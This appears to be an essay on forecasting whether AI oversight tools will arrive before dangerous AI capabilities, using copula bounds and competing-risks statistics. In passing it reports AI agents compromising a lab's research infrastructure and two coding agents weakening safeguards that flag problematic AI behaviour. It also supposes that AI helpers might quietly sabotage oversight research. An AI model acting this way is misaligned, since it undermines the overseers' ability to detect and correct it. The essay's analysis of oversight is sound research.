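P(T_S < T_C) ≥ P(T_S ≤ t and T_C > t) = F_S(t) − C(F_S(t), F_C(t)) ≥ F_S(t) − F_C(t).

The last step holds because both events can't be more likely to have happened than the capability event alone. The inequality is true for every t, so the forecaster can use the date that makes the right-hand side largest. Swapping the two events gives a minimum for the chance that the capability comes first, and therefore a maximum for the detector:

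max(0, largest F_S(t) − F_C(t)) ≤ P(T_S < T_C) ≤ 1 − max(0, largest F_C(t) − F_S(t)).

In the running example, the capability is more likely than the detector to have arrived by any given date, so the floor on the detector's probability of coming first is 0. The two curves are furthest apart at 4.9 years, when the capability has a 60% chance of having arrived and the detector has a 40% chance. Subtracting that difference of 0.20 from 1 gives a ceiling of 0.80. Two people could therefore agree on both timelines while one gives the detector a 0% chance of coming first and the other gives it an 80% chance.

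Joint distributions with these two timelines can reach both extremes. The detector never comes first if it always takes exactly one and a half times as long as the capability. The probability that it comes first is 0.80 if the slowest fifth of its timeline is paired with the fastest fifth of the capability's, and every other point on its timeline is paired with a point 20 percentiles later on the capability's. In the futures where the detector comes second, the capability arrives within about 2 years and the detector takes almost 12 years or longer. In the other futures the detector comes first, but more than half the time its lead is less than four months. For example, if the detector arrives at its median of 6 years, the capability arrives about a month later.

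It is contrived as an exact description, but something like it would happen if developers held the dangerous model back until a detector was ready, except in a minority of futures where the capability surprised everyone.

### From Kolmogorov's question to a correction in 2025

Andrei Kolmogorov asked what can be said about the distribution of the sum of two random quantities if only their separate distributions are known. *Inequalities for a distribution function of a sum of two random variables* (Makarov, 1981) gave the exact bounds, and Ludger Rüschendorf found them independently. The bounds on the race are a special case, because T_S < T_C means that the sum of T_S and −T_C is below zero.

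Makarov's proof was hard going. Frank, Nelsen and Schweizer (1987), in *Best-possible bounds for the distribution of a sum*, called it cumbersome and showed that the bounds follow from an inequality about copulas that mathematicians had known for years. They also constructed copulas that reach the bounds and worked out formulas for common distributions. For two bell curves with the same spread, such as the logarithms of the times here, the formula gives a ceiling of

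2Φ(−ln(6/4) / (2 × 0.8)) = 0.80,

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below x.

The formula also shows how far apart two timelines must be to establish which event is more likely to come first. If the capability's median is 4 years and the spreads stay the same, the detector's median must be nearly 12 years for the ceiling to fall to 50%. Only beyond that point can a forecaster say the capability will probably come first without assuming anything about dependence. The shape of the curves matters less. With constant hazards instead of lognormal times, and the original medians of 6 and 4 years, the ceiling is 85%.

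*Probabilistic arithmetic. I* (Downs and Williamson, 1990) extended the bounds to differences, products and ratios and gave numerical methods for computing them. The work grew out of an attempt to let computers do arithmetic on random quantities as easily as on numbers. In the thesis behind the paper, *Probabilistic Arithmetic*, Williamson concluded that dependence was a bigger obstacle than the calculations, and recommended using the bounds to test how much a result relies on assuming independence.

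Their formula for differences contained an error that later work repeated. *Bounds on the Distribution of a Sum of Two Random Variables* (Zhang and Richardson, 2025) traces it to a step that leaves out the probability of a quantity being exactly equal to a given value. That probability is zero for a continuous time, so the error doesn't affect the 0.80 above, but it matters when ties are possible. The old upper bound on a difference is still correct despite its faulty proof, but the old lower bound can be too low.

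Doctors face much the same problem. A trial can show how patients do with and without a treatment, but it can't observe any patient both ways, so the share who benefit depends on an unknown copula. *High confidence inference on the probability an individual benefits from treatment* (2022) applies these bounds to that share. In an example by Zhang and Richardson, patients score 0, 1 or 2. Half would score 2 without the treatment, and 70% would score 0 with it. Those shares add up to 120%, so at least 20% of patients must belong to both groups and fall from 2 to 0, whereas the old formula puts the minimum at zero.

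AI forecasters run into ties whenever they give dates by year. Suppose the running example is rounded to whole years, and the detector has to arrive in a strictly earlier year to count as first. The ceiling becomes

1 − largest [F_C(t) − P(T_S < t)].

The capability has a 50% chance of arriving by the end of year 4, and the detector has a 19% chance of arriving before year 4 begins, so the probability that the detector arrives first is at most 0.69. The old formula gives an upper bound of 0.80, which is correct but looser than necessary. If ties count as the detector arriving first, the upper bound is 0.80 and the lower bound rises from 0 to 0.04.

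Each of these bounds is the best possible for one question at a time. The chance that the detector arrives at least a year before the capability could be as high as 69%. But under the copula that gives the detector its maximum 80% chance of arriving first, it has only about a 17% chance of arriving at least a year earlier. No single copula reaches both limits, so a forecaster can't combine the most favourable answer to each question into one scenario.

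The analysis so far assumes that the timelines are correct. If each curve could be off by 5 percentage points at any date, the ceiling in the running example would rise from 0.80 to 0.90. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk in Marginal Problems via Optimal Transport* (2023) generalizes the bounds to timelines that may be wrong. Forecasters who build the detector's timeline from stages, such as research, engineering and testing, face the dependence problem again within T_S, between the durations of the stages. With more than two stages, the best bounds are harder to compute. *Computing Best-Possible Bounds for the Distribution of a Sum of Several Variables* (Kreinovich and Ferson) shows that finding them is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the number of stages grows.

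### Assuming a Gaussian copula

A range from 0 to 0.80 is too wide to be much use in making a decision. Kim (2014), in *Identifying the Distribution of Treatment Effects under Support Restrictions*, similarly complained that bounds on treatment effects are often too wide to be informative. The usual remedy is to choose a one-parameter family of copulas. The most familiar is the *Gaussian copula*, which for lognormal times means that the logarithms of the two times follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ.

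The calculation is then short. The difference ln T_S − ln T_C also follows a bell curve. Its mean is μ_S − μ_C, where μ_S and μ_C are the logarithms of the two medians, and its variance is var_S + var_C − 2ρ sd_S sd_C. The detector comes first when the difference is below zero, so

P(T_S < T_C) = Φ((μ_C − μ_S) / √(var_S + var_C − 2ρ sd_S sd_C)).

For the running example, this gives:

| Correlation ρ | Standard deviation of the difference in logs | Chance that oversight comes first |
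|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.60 | 0.40 |
| −0.5 | 1.39 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 1.13 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.36 | 0.13 |

In this example, correlation between the two timelines makes the detector less likely to come first. The detector typically takes 1.5 times as long as the capability, so it comes first only if it speeds up by more than that factor relative to the capability. Correlation makes this rarer because capabilities research tends to be fast when oversight research is fast, which cancels part of the detector's gain. At a correlation of 1 the whole gain cancels, and the detector never comes first. If the detector had the earlier median, correlation would make it more likely to come first.

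Shared luck cancels completely only if the two timelines are equally spread. If the detector's standard deviation rises from 0.8 to 1.2, shared luck moves the detector's arrival more than the capability's. Even with perfect correlation, the detector would then arrive first about 16% of the time, in the futures where everything goes very fast. The result also assumes that each timeline stays fixed when the correlation changes. A policy that made oversight keep pace with capabilities would probably change the detector's median as well as the correlation, and the table can't show that effect.

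The numbers in the table are surprisingly low. A Gaussian copula never gives the detector more than a 0.40 chance of coming first, although the general ceiling is 0.80. The *average* difference between the logarithms of the two times is the same for every copula, and here it favours the capability by a factor of 1.5. With a Gaussian copula, this difference follows a bell curve, which is symmetric, so the capability comes first in more than half of the futures. The arrangement that reaches 0.80 has the same average but is very lopsided, with the detector arriving slightly earlier in most futures and much later in a few. A Gaussian copula can't produce that pattern from these timelines at any value of ρ.

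So a forecaster who tries every correlation from −1 to 1 and reports "between 0 and 40%" has missed half of the full range. Leaving out that half may be reasonable if there are grounds for thinking the gap is roughly symmetric, but the result then depends as much on the choice of copula family as on the timelines.

### Comparing medians and multiplying

Comparing medians doesn't always show which event is more likely to come first. With medians of 4 years for the capability and 6 for the detector, the capability is more likely to come first under any Gaussian copula, but in the 0.80 arrangement the detector usually does. The medians also don't determine how likely each order is. With the same two medians, the probability that the detector comes first is 0.36 at a correlation of zero and 0.13 at a correlation of 0.9.

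Identical timelines make the point more sharply. In 2025, Amodei's goal for interpretability and his date for the "country of geniuses" fell at about the same time, and it is tempting to read that as a fifty-fifty race. But if F_S and F_C are the same curve, the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 1. The detector could arrive a day before the capability in nearly every future, as long as it was extremely late in the few that remained. Zhang and Richardson use a case like this to show that a bound can be the best possible and still be out of reach. With two times spread evenly over the same interval, some copulas bring the chance of one coming first as close to 1 as anyone likes, but none brings it to exactly 1. (The copula that textbooks would suggest for the job makes every race a tie.)

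Multiplying probabilities from the two timelines is more defensible, but people often multiply the wrong ones. Suppose there is a 41% chance that the detector has arrived by year 5 and a 39% chance that the capability has not. If the two times are independent, the product, 16%, is the chance that at year 5 there is a detector and no dangerous model. This is lower than the chance that oversight comes first, because it leaves out cases where the detector arrived first but the capability followed by year 5, and cases where neither has arrived by year 5 but the detector will arrive first. Under independence, the chance that oversight comes first is the detector's cumulative incidence over all future dates, which is 36%.

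The 0.36 is still only one of many possible answers. It assumes that the two times are independent, which is usually defended on the grounds that nobody has evidence of a link between them. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004), in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*, a report for Sandia National Laboratories, list this reasoning among the common errors of risk analysts. They argue that a lack of evidence about dependence is a reason to compute the bounds, because independence is itself a strong claim about how two quantities are related.

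Evidence of zero correlation would not justify assuming independence either. Ferson and colleagues took two quantities, each equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 25, and computed bounds on their sum, once with no information about dependence and once with the correlation fixed at zero. Fixing the correlation hardly narrowed the bounds, and at the extremes it did not narrow them at all. Similarly, in the arrangement that gives the detector an 80% chance of coming first, the correlation between the logarithms of the two times is only about −0.02 to −0.10, depending on how the times are paired in the futures where the detector comes second. A forecaster who somehow measured that correlation, found it close to zero and assumed independence would report 36% instead of 80%.

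## What makes the two arrival times depend on each other?

Each arrival will happen only once, so nobody can measure the correlation between the two dates, but forecasters can consider what would link them. AI may be speeding up research on both sides. Oversight researchers need strong models to study, and they compete with capabilities researchers for chips and staff. A warning sign can make a developer stop, and many plans for oversight rely on help from AI that may not be trustworthy. Some of these links make oversight more likely to arrive first, and others favour the dangerous capability. The correlation alone doesn't show which side a link favours, because two links can produce the same correlation and have opposite effects on which arrives first.

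### When everything speeds up

Go back to constant hazards, with median arrivals of 6 years for the detector and 4 for the dangerous capability. If the two times are independent, the detector comes first with probability

P(T_S < T_C) = h_S / (h_S + h_C) = 0.116 / (0.116 + 0.173) = 0.40.

If AI multiplies the oversight hazard by a and the capability hazard by b, the probability that oversight arrives first becomes 1 / (1 + 1.5 × b/a), so only the ratio of the two speed-ups matters.

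| What AI speeds up | Chance that oversight comes first | Median wait from dangerous model to detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 1.6 years |
| Both, twofold | 0.40 | 0.8 years |
| Capabilities only, twofold | 0.25 | 3.5 years |
| Capabilities twofold, oversight by half | 0.33 | 1.7 years |
| Oversight only, twofold | 0.57 | detector leads by 0.8 years |

In practice the size of the speed-up is uncertain. Suppose that all research will run at either half speed or double speed, with even odds. The two dates now tend to be early together or late together, and their correlation is about 0.21. But the detector's chance of coming first is 0.40 in the slow future and 0.40 in the fast one, so it is 0.40 overall. (The medians shift to about 5.6 and 3.7 years. Running everything 7% slower puts them back at 6 and 4 without changing the odds.)

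This holds even if the hazards change over time. Suppose a clock counts research done instead of days passed, and each event happens at some unknown reading of that clock. If research speeds up, slows down or stops for a year, both calendar dates will move, but the event with the lower reading will still happen first.

However, AI doesn't speed up both sides equally, because some oversight work takes a fixed amount of calendar time. Suppose the detector also needs a year of outside trials that AI can't shorten. Its chance of coming first is then 0.34 at normal research speed, 0.28 if AI doubles the speed of all other research, and 0.07 if AI makes that research ten times as fast.

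Adding a common speed factor to the two independent lognormal timelines, with the same spread as each of them, raises their correlation from 0 to 0.5 but leaves the detector's chance at 0.36. The factor cancels out of ln T_S − ln T_C, so the standard deviation of that difference stays at 1.13. Each timeline gets wider, however, and the 80% range for the capability changes from 1.4–11.2 years to 0.9–17 years. In the correlation table for lognormal times, the same rise in correlation cut the detector's chance from 0.36 to 0.31 because the table kept each timeline's spread fixed, which reduced the standard deviation of the difference.

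The table kept the spread of each timeline fixed, so a correlation of 0.5 requires half of each timeline's variance to be shared. The detector is expected to arrive second, and it comes first only if independent variation reverses the order. With less of that variation, the probability that the detector arrives first falls to 0.31.

Which calculation applies depends on whether the forecasters accounted for AI speeding up research. If they didn't, a shared speed-up adds new uncertainty and doesn't change the odds. If their ranges are wide partly because they don't know how large the speed-up will be, the two arrival times already share some of that uncertainty, and the lower figure is the right one. The second case presumably applies to forecasters who have thought about AI-driven research.

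### Is the acceleration shared?

The most detailed outside evidence on capabilities is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the evaluators spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, with the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal figures on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use.

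METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, that score had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

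METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, although Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. The assessment wasn't a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take the 80% figure largely on trust.

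If the capability hazard had risen by a factor of 1.9 while oversight research continued at the same pace, the detector's chance of arriving first in the running example would be 0.26, or between 0.19 and 0.31 across METR's interval. This estimate is crude because growth in a benchmark score is not the same as growth in a hazard. It also counts the acceleration twice if the forecasters had already allowed for it, though many probably hadn't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

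OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), examined the tasks its researchers delegate to AI agents. It estimated that in October agents finished 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) describes how success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise could reflect better delegation as well as better agents. Under either explanation, these figures don't measure how much faster the next model arrives.

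Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress in October, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. By the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, had described AI that helps build its successors as a major factor in recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless something changed in those few weeks or they refer to different things.

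There doesn't seem to be a comparable growth rate for safety research, only tests of particular skills. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. This is a strong result for problems where a score shows whether a method works.

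Models do less well at judging which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, asked models to pick the better safety proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. Newer models didn't improve on it. Sarah Wang's November rerun, *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), found that two other recent models scored near chance.

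So the answer may depend on how a forecaster words the oversight event. In the running example, the detector has to catch 95% of planted lies in a fixed public test, and agents like those of Chen and colleagues could try thousands of methods and score each one on that test. But for a goal like "reliably detect most model problems", people have to decide which problems matter and whether a test is any good. AI could therefore bring T_S in this invented example forward about as fast as T_C, while the oversight people actually want falls further behind.

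There is also an argument that safety research should gain more from AI than capabilities research does. It starts from a calculation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but not on the Anthropic assessment, treats a model's capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic improvements. Training compute isn't growing faster than before, so doubling the rate of overall progress requires algorithmic progress to go perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. Algorithmic progress depends on both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, a standard formula from economics implies that labour has to speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 times, since the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster. Anthropic staff informally put their own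 speed-up at about 12 times.

The same formula can be applied to oversight. If labour has a weight of 0.5 in capabilities research, a ninefold speed-up of labour makes algorithmic progress 9^0.5 = 3 times as fast. If oversight research depends less on large experiments, so that labour has a weight of 0.8, the same speed-up makes oversight progress 9^0.8 = 5.8 times as fast. The weight of 0.8 is invented, and the argument assumes that an hour of AI labour contributes as much to oversight research as to capabilities research. The results from *TASTE* are a reason to doubt that assumption.

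### More time or better models?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a reason to think that speed hurts safety. If a race makes a developer move twice as fast as it otherwise would, safety researchers have half as long to work with models at each capability level before more capable ones replace them. All else being equal, less safety progress happens at each level, and less has accumulated by the time the dangerous level arrives.

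People who favour racing reply that alignment research needs frontier models. Results from weak models often don't carry over to strong ones, and strong models can do some of the research themselves. Slowing AI development would therefore slow safety research too, and gain little.

Suppose a year of safety work is worth 1 unit at the first level of capability, 2 at the second, 4 at the third and 8 at the fourth. These numbers are invented and favor the reply. A developer that spends a year at each level accumulates 15 units, while one that spends six months at each accumulates 7.5. Racing halves the total, even though safety work is eight times as productive at the fourth level as at the first, because the slower developer reaches the same levels. For racing to do no harm, safety work at each level would have to go twice as fast, as in the shared-clock case.

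But a better version of the reply is about *when* to go slowly. If the developer rushes through the first three levels in 18 months and then spends two and a half years at the fourth, it takes the same four years and accumulates 23.5 units. If it can't stop at the fourth level, it accumulates only 7.5. The plan is therefore better than a steady pace only if the developer has more than a 47% chance of managing to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that competition weakens a developer's ability to stop, and they note that much of safety research, such as tests for dangerous capabilities, is of little use to a developer that can't act on the results.

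The dependence on frontier models affects the race in a similar way. Suppose neither the detector nor the dangerous model can arrive until some intermediate model exists, and the median wait from then is 6 years for the detector and 4 years for the dangerous model. A pause before the intermediate model delays both events equally. It makes their calendar dates more uncertain and more correlated, but the detector's chance of arriving first stays at 0.40. If developers instead pause after the intermediate model exists, while oversight researchers keep studying it, a one-year pause raises that chance to 0.47 and a two-year pause raises it to 0.52. However, the most useful model to study may be only slightly weaker than the dangerous one, which leaves little room for a pause between them.

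Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that many risks need social responses, such as legislation or an agreement between the United States and China, and that frontier models can't speed these up much. The calculation with a fixed year of outside trials fits that kind of oversight better.

### Competition for chips and staff

Chips that are training the next model can't also run experiments on detectors. When the supply of chips is fixed, using more of them for training brings the dangerous capability forward and delays the detector.

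Suppose a developer devotes 90 units of resources to capabilities and 10 to oversight, and each hazard is proportional to the resources behind it. Moving 5 units to oversight cuts the capability hazard by only 6% but raises the oversight hazard by 50%, so the detector's chance of arriving first rises from 0.40 to 0.51. Research rarely scales that well, and if each hazard grows only with the square root of resources, the chance rises to 0.46. In both cases, the transfer raises the oversight hazard by a much larger percentage than it cuts the capability hazard.

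Uncertainty about the budget matters less. If hazards are proportional and oversight is equally likely to get 15 units or 5, its chance of arriving first is 0.51 with 15 units and 0.24 with 5. The average is 0.38, close to the 0.40 for a known budget of 10 units, even though the two arrival dates are negatively dependent. A forecaster would learn more from the actual budget than from an estimate of the correlation.

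The actual budget is hard to find out. METR planned to check how Anthropic divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but according to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic does propose making compute allocation public, along with two other things. Promises about budgets are not a reliable substitute for that information. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recall reports that OpenAI did not keep its commitment to give 20% of its secured computing power to its Superalignment team, which it disbanded in 2024.

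Staff may be shifting toward safety work. OpenAI's tally of contributions to safety and alignment, in workweeks, rose 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. The tally is a rough measure of effort, so it doesn't show that oversight research progressed 77% faster. As agents do more of the work, competition for staff may matter less and competition for chips more. The median researcher in OpenAI's survey said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the agents, but only 30% of its compute.

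### Stopping at a warning sign

OpenAI attributed part of that 77% to the aftermath of a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The company had also discovered that its agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September before the November report, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its latest models intended for release. So the same warning sign both slowed capabilities work and moved people into safety work.

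Restraint of this kind makes the two dates positively dependent, because developers respond to a dangerous model that is about to arrive early by delaying it and working harder on the detector. Positive dependence lowered the detector's chance of coming first in the correlation table, but here it raises that chance. Suppose that in half of the futures where the dangerous capability would have come first, developers see a warning and hold the model back until the detector is ready. The detector's chance of coming first then rises from 0.40 to 0.70. The capability's own timeline also moves later, whereas it was held fixed in the table.

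Even a real pause may not delay the dangerous capability much, because the compute can move to other models. On August 7, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on Astra to more secure environments. The following week, the chips allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop, so the total hardly changed. OpenAI concluded that compute under new controls will naturally flow to other uses. If one of those other models could also become dangerous, the restriction affects which model reaches the dangerous capability first more than it affects T_C.

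The warning also has to come early enough, and someone has to accept it as a warning. If developers stop only when a model completes the sabotage exercise, the capability event has already happened, and stopping can't change which event came first. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

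Some people inside the companies want restraint that doesn't wait for the next incident. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind* (2026). He also called for companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. A delay of fixed length, agreed in advance, gives the detector more time whether or not anyone notices a warning, so it adds no dependence between the dates.

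### When the helpers can't be trusted

Much of the hope for faster oversight rests on AI doing the work, but the dishonesty that a detector is supposed to catch could also spoil that work. In a small early example, EconoTimes reports, citing an OpenAI incident report of October 20, that two internal coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

Adding more layers of oversight helps less if they share a weakness. Dung and Mai (2025) give the extreme cases in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safety techniques each fail one time in ten, all ten fail together one time in ten billion when the failures are independent, but one time in ten when the techniques always fail together. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven ways of failing and tentatively concluded that many, but not all, of the failures are shared. A sudden jump in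 capabilities, for instance, could defeat several techniques at once. Their analysis is theoretical, so they identify plausible links between failures but don't measure how strong those links are.

Shared failure means that the detector is late in the futures where the models are most dangerous. Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI helpers are trustworthy and double the speed of both capabilities and oversight research. In the other 30% of futures, they double the speed of capabilities research but quietly do such bad oversight work that oversight research runs at half its normal speed. The detector's chance of arriving first is 0.40 with trustworthy helpers and 0.14 with untrustworthy ones, which averages to 0.32.

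If helpers become untrustworthy only after the dangerous capability has arrived, the race probability doesn't change, because the detector has already lost the race. But the wait for the detector could then become very long or never end. In Slud and Rubinstein's terms, ρ is below 1. If the helpers are instead untrustworthy from the start, a forecaster who reports only the average of 0.32 leaves out the more important number, 0.14, which applies to the futures in which people most need a working lie detector.

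## Which assumptions or extra data would make the race estimable?

Arguments about chips, budgets and warning signs can suggest how the two dates are linked, but they don't measure the link. Tsiatis proved that records of first arrivals can't measure it either. Statisticians have since found several ways around the theorem, but each requires either a further assumption or more data than which event came first and when.

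The extra assumptions also require data on many comparable races. An observer with a long record of such races could already estimate the probability that oversight arrives first without these assumptions. They are for recovering the separate timelines of oversight and dangerous capabilities and the dependence between them, which a developer would need to predict what a pause would do.

### Factors that shift the arrival times

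Sorting the races into groups can help if the analyst knows how the groups are related, but not by itself. James Heckman and Bo Honoré proved this in *The identifiability of the competing risks model*, assuming that each observed factor, such as a developer's supply of chips, multiplies a hazard by the same amount at every date.

To see why this helps, suppose that each race has a hidden speed that multiplies both hazards. The speeds follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. At average speed the capability hazard is 1/4 per year and the oversight hazard is 1/6, which puts the medians at 4 and 6 years. Some developers have extra chips, which double their capability hazard and do nothing for their detectors. Among the races still open, the yearly rates of first arrival are then:

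| | At the start | At year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability first, ordinary chips | 25% | 9.4% |
| Capability first, extra chips | 50% | 13.6% |
| Oversight first, ordinary chips | 16.7% | 6.3% |
| Oversight first, extra chips | 16.7% | 4.5% |

The last two rows start equal and then diverge, although chips have no effect on detectors here. With extra chips, the fast races end sooner, so the races still undecided at year 4 are slower ones, in which detectors also take longer. If the two dates were independent, the rows would stay equal.

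Heckman and Taber outline the general proof in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*. At the very start, the fast races haven't dropped out yet, so the earliest arrivals give the true effect of each factor. The analyst then fixes one date and compares races with every combination of effects, which traces out the dependence between the two arrival times. Finally, races in which the capability hazard is close to zero give the detector's own timeline, because the capability almost never arrives first.

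The proof needs factors that can move either hazard from almost nothing to very high, in any combination. For AI, this would mean finding a developer comparable to OpenAI or Anthropic except that it had practically no chance of building the dangerous model. Abbring and Van den Berg, in *The identifiability of the mixed proportional hazards competing risks model*, proved that weaker conditions are enough when the dependence comes from hidden factors like the speed above. But Lo and Wilke (2022), in *A single risk approach to the semiparametric copula competing risks model*, call this kind of identification weak, partly because it relies on arrivals close to time zero. A race between deception and detection has no agreed starting date, so it's unclear which arrivals would count as early.

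Data can at least contradict the assumption of proportional hazards, since the same baseline hazards and dependence have to fit every kind of race. But Heckman and Taber describe a model that is identified in the usual sense and still cannot be estimated consistently without further restrictions. Even in models that can be estimated, the error sometimes shrinks only with the logarithm of the sample size. An analyst with a thousand races would then need a million to halve the error.

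### A factor that moves only one date

In the chips example, the gap between the last two rows is evidence of dependence only if chips really do nothing for detectors. Economists call this kind of assumption an *exclusion restriction*. Hiabu, Lo and Wilke (2023), in *Identifiability and estimation of the competing risks model under exclusion restrictions*, used two of them, one factor that moves only the first date and another that moves only the second. They assumed nothing about the shape of either timeline. They did assume an *Archimedean* copula, which means that some function φ turns the joint probability into a sum:

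φ(share of races still open at t) = φ(P(T_S > t)) + φ(P(T_C > t)).

Suppose that grants for detector research double the oversight hazard and do nothing for capabilities. With the same hidden speeds as before, the shares of races still open at year 4 are:

| | No grants | Grants |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chips | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| Extra chips | 27.3% | 23.1% |

If the dates were independent, extra chips would cut the share by the same proportion in both columns, and the bottom right figure would be 21.8%. Hidden speeds of this kind produce a Clayton copula, for which φ(u) = (u^−θ − 1)/θ, with θ = 1 here. Applying φ to the four shares gives 1.67 and 2.33 in the top row and 2.67 and 3.33 in the bottom row, so extra chips add exactly 1 in both columns. No other value of θ makes the increase the same in both columns, so the four shares are enough to identify the dependence.

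But the difference between 23.1% and 21.8% is small, so an analyst who used only these four shares would need about 12,700 races in each group, or 51,000 altogether, to detect the dependence at two standard errors. Hiabu and colleagues tested their own method on simulated samples of 100,000, measuring dependence with Kendall's τ, which is twice the concordance minus one. The true value was 0.2, and nine in ten of their estimates fell between about 0.21 and 0.24. They found that the estimates become very noisy or biased with fewer observations.

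Their method needs factors that vary continuously. Isfandiyor Akhmedov's *Refutable Exclusion Restrictions in Competing Risks with Categorical Covariates* extends it to yes-or-no factors and also uses data on which event came first. In simulations with the weakest factors and 8,000 cases, data on the share of cases in which neither event had happened yet usefully narrowed the range of possible dependence between the events in only 36% to 47% of the usable runs. Adding data on which event came first raised this to over 99%, but with 2,000 cases the figure was only 11% to 27%. When the factors were stronger, one of the two events hardly ever came first in some groups, and at the strongest setting with 2,000 cases, no runs were usable.

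Exclusion restrictions have the advantage that data can refute them. If no single value of θ fits all the groups at every date, something in the model is wrong, but the analyst can't tell from this alone whether the fault is in the exclusions, the family of copulas, or the assumption that the dependence is equally strong in every group.

It is hard to find a convincing exclusion for AI, meaning a variable that affects the date of one event but not the other. Chip supply is a poor choice because oversight researchers need chips too. A grant for detector research may also help capabilities, if understanding a model makes it easier to improve. Even something that affects only capabilities at first can change the detector's date later, if developers react to an early dangerous model. Awarding grants by lottery would ensure that the winners weren't chosen because they were already ahead, but capabilities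 researchers could still use the results.

### Several races at the same developer

Heckman and Taber also report a theorem of Honoré's that needs two waiting times for each person or firm but no observed factors. If a hidden factor stays the same across both waits and nothing else links them, the data identify how that factor varies and what the hazards are apart from it, once one of these is given an arbitrary scale. Abbring and Van den Berg extend their result on competing risks to subjects who go through several races.

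The AI counterpart would be one developer with many models. Each new model starts a race between a detector that works on it and some dangerous use of it, and a developer that is slow with detectors for one model would tend to be slow for others. The statistical model assumes that a constant hidden factor makes a developer's waits tend to be long together or short together, so data showing that long waits usually follow short ones would contradict it too.

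The assumption of constancy is doubtful. OpenAI moved people into safety work after its July 2026 incident, so its next race didn't start from the same position as the last. AI is also changing how fast developers work. Another of Honoré's theorems allows the first wait to affect the second, but it again requires observed factors.

### Assuming some of the answer

An analyst can also assume how the two timelines depend on each other. Zheng and Klein proved in 1995 that first arrivals determine both timelines if the copula, which describes that dependence, is known, as Lindqvist explains in *Competing Risks* (2006). In the invented record of 100 races, the detector's chance of arriving by year three was 0.34 assuming independence. With the same constant ratio of hazards, a Clayton copula gives 0.38 if θ is 1 and 0.47 if θ is 8. All three assumptions fit the record perfectly. Lo and Wilke warn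 that assuming the wrong degree of dependence can bias the results considerably.

In AI, the copula would have to come from expert opinion about budgets, shared tools and so on. That may be reasonable. Lindqvist, in a shorter version of the article, defends using prior beliefs to model what lies behind the observable data. But the experts' opinions about dependence then need as much scrutiny as the dates they forecast.

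*Timelines known, dependence unknown.* This is closer to the position of AI forecasters, who at least have timelines. Schwarz, Jongbloed and Van Keilegom (2012), in *On the identifiability of copulas in bivariate competing risks models*, started from a simple identity:

P(both events by t) = F_S(t) + F_C(t) − P(race decided by t).

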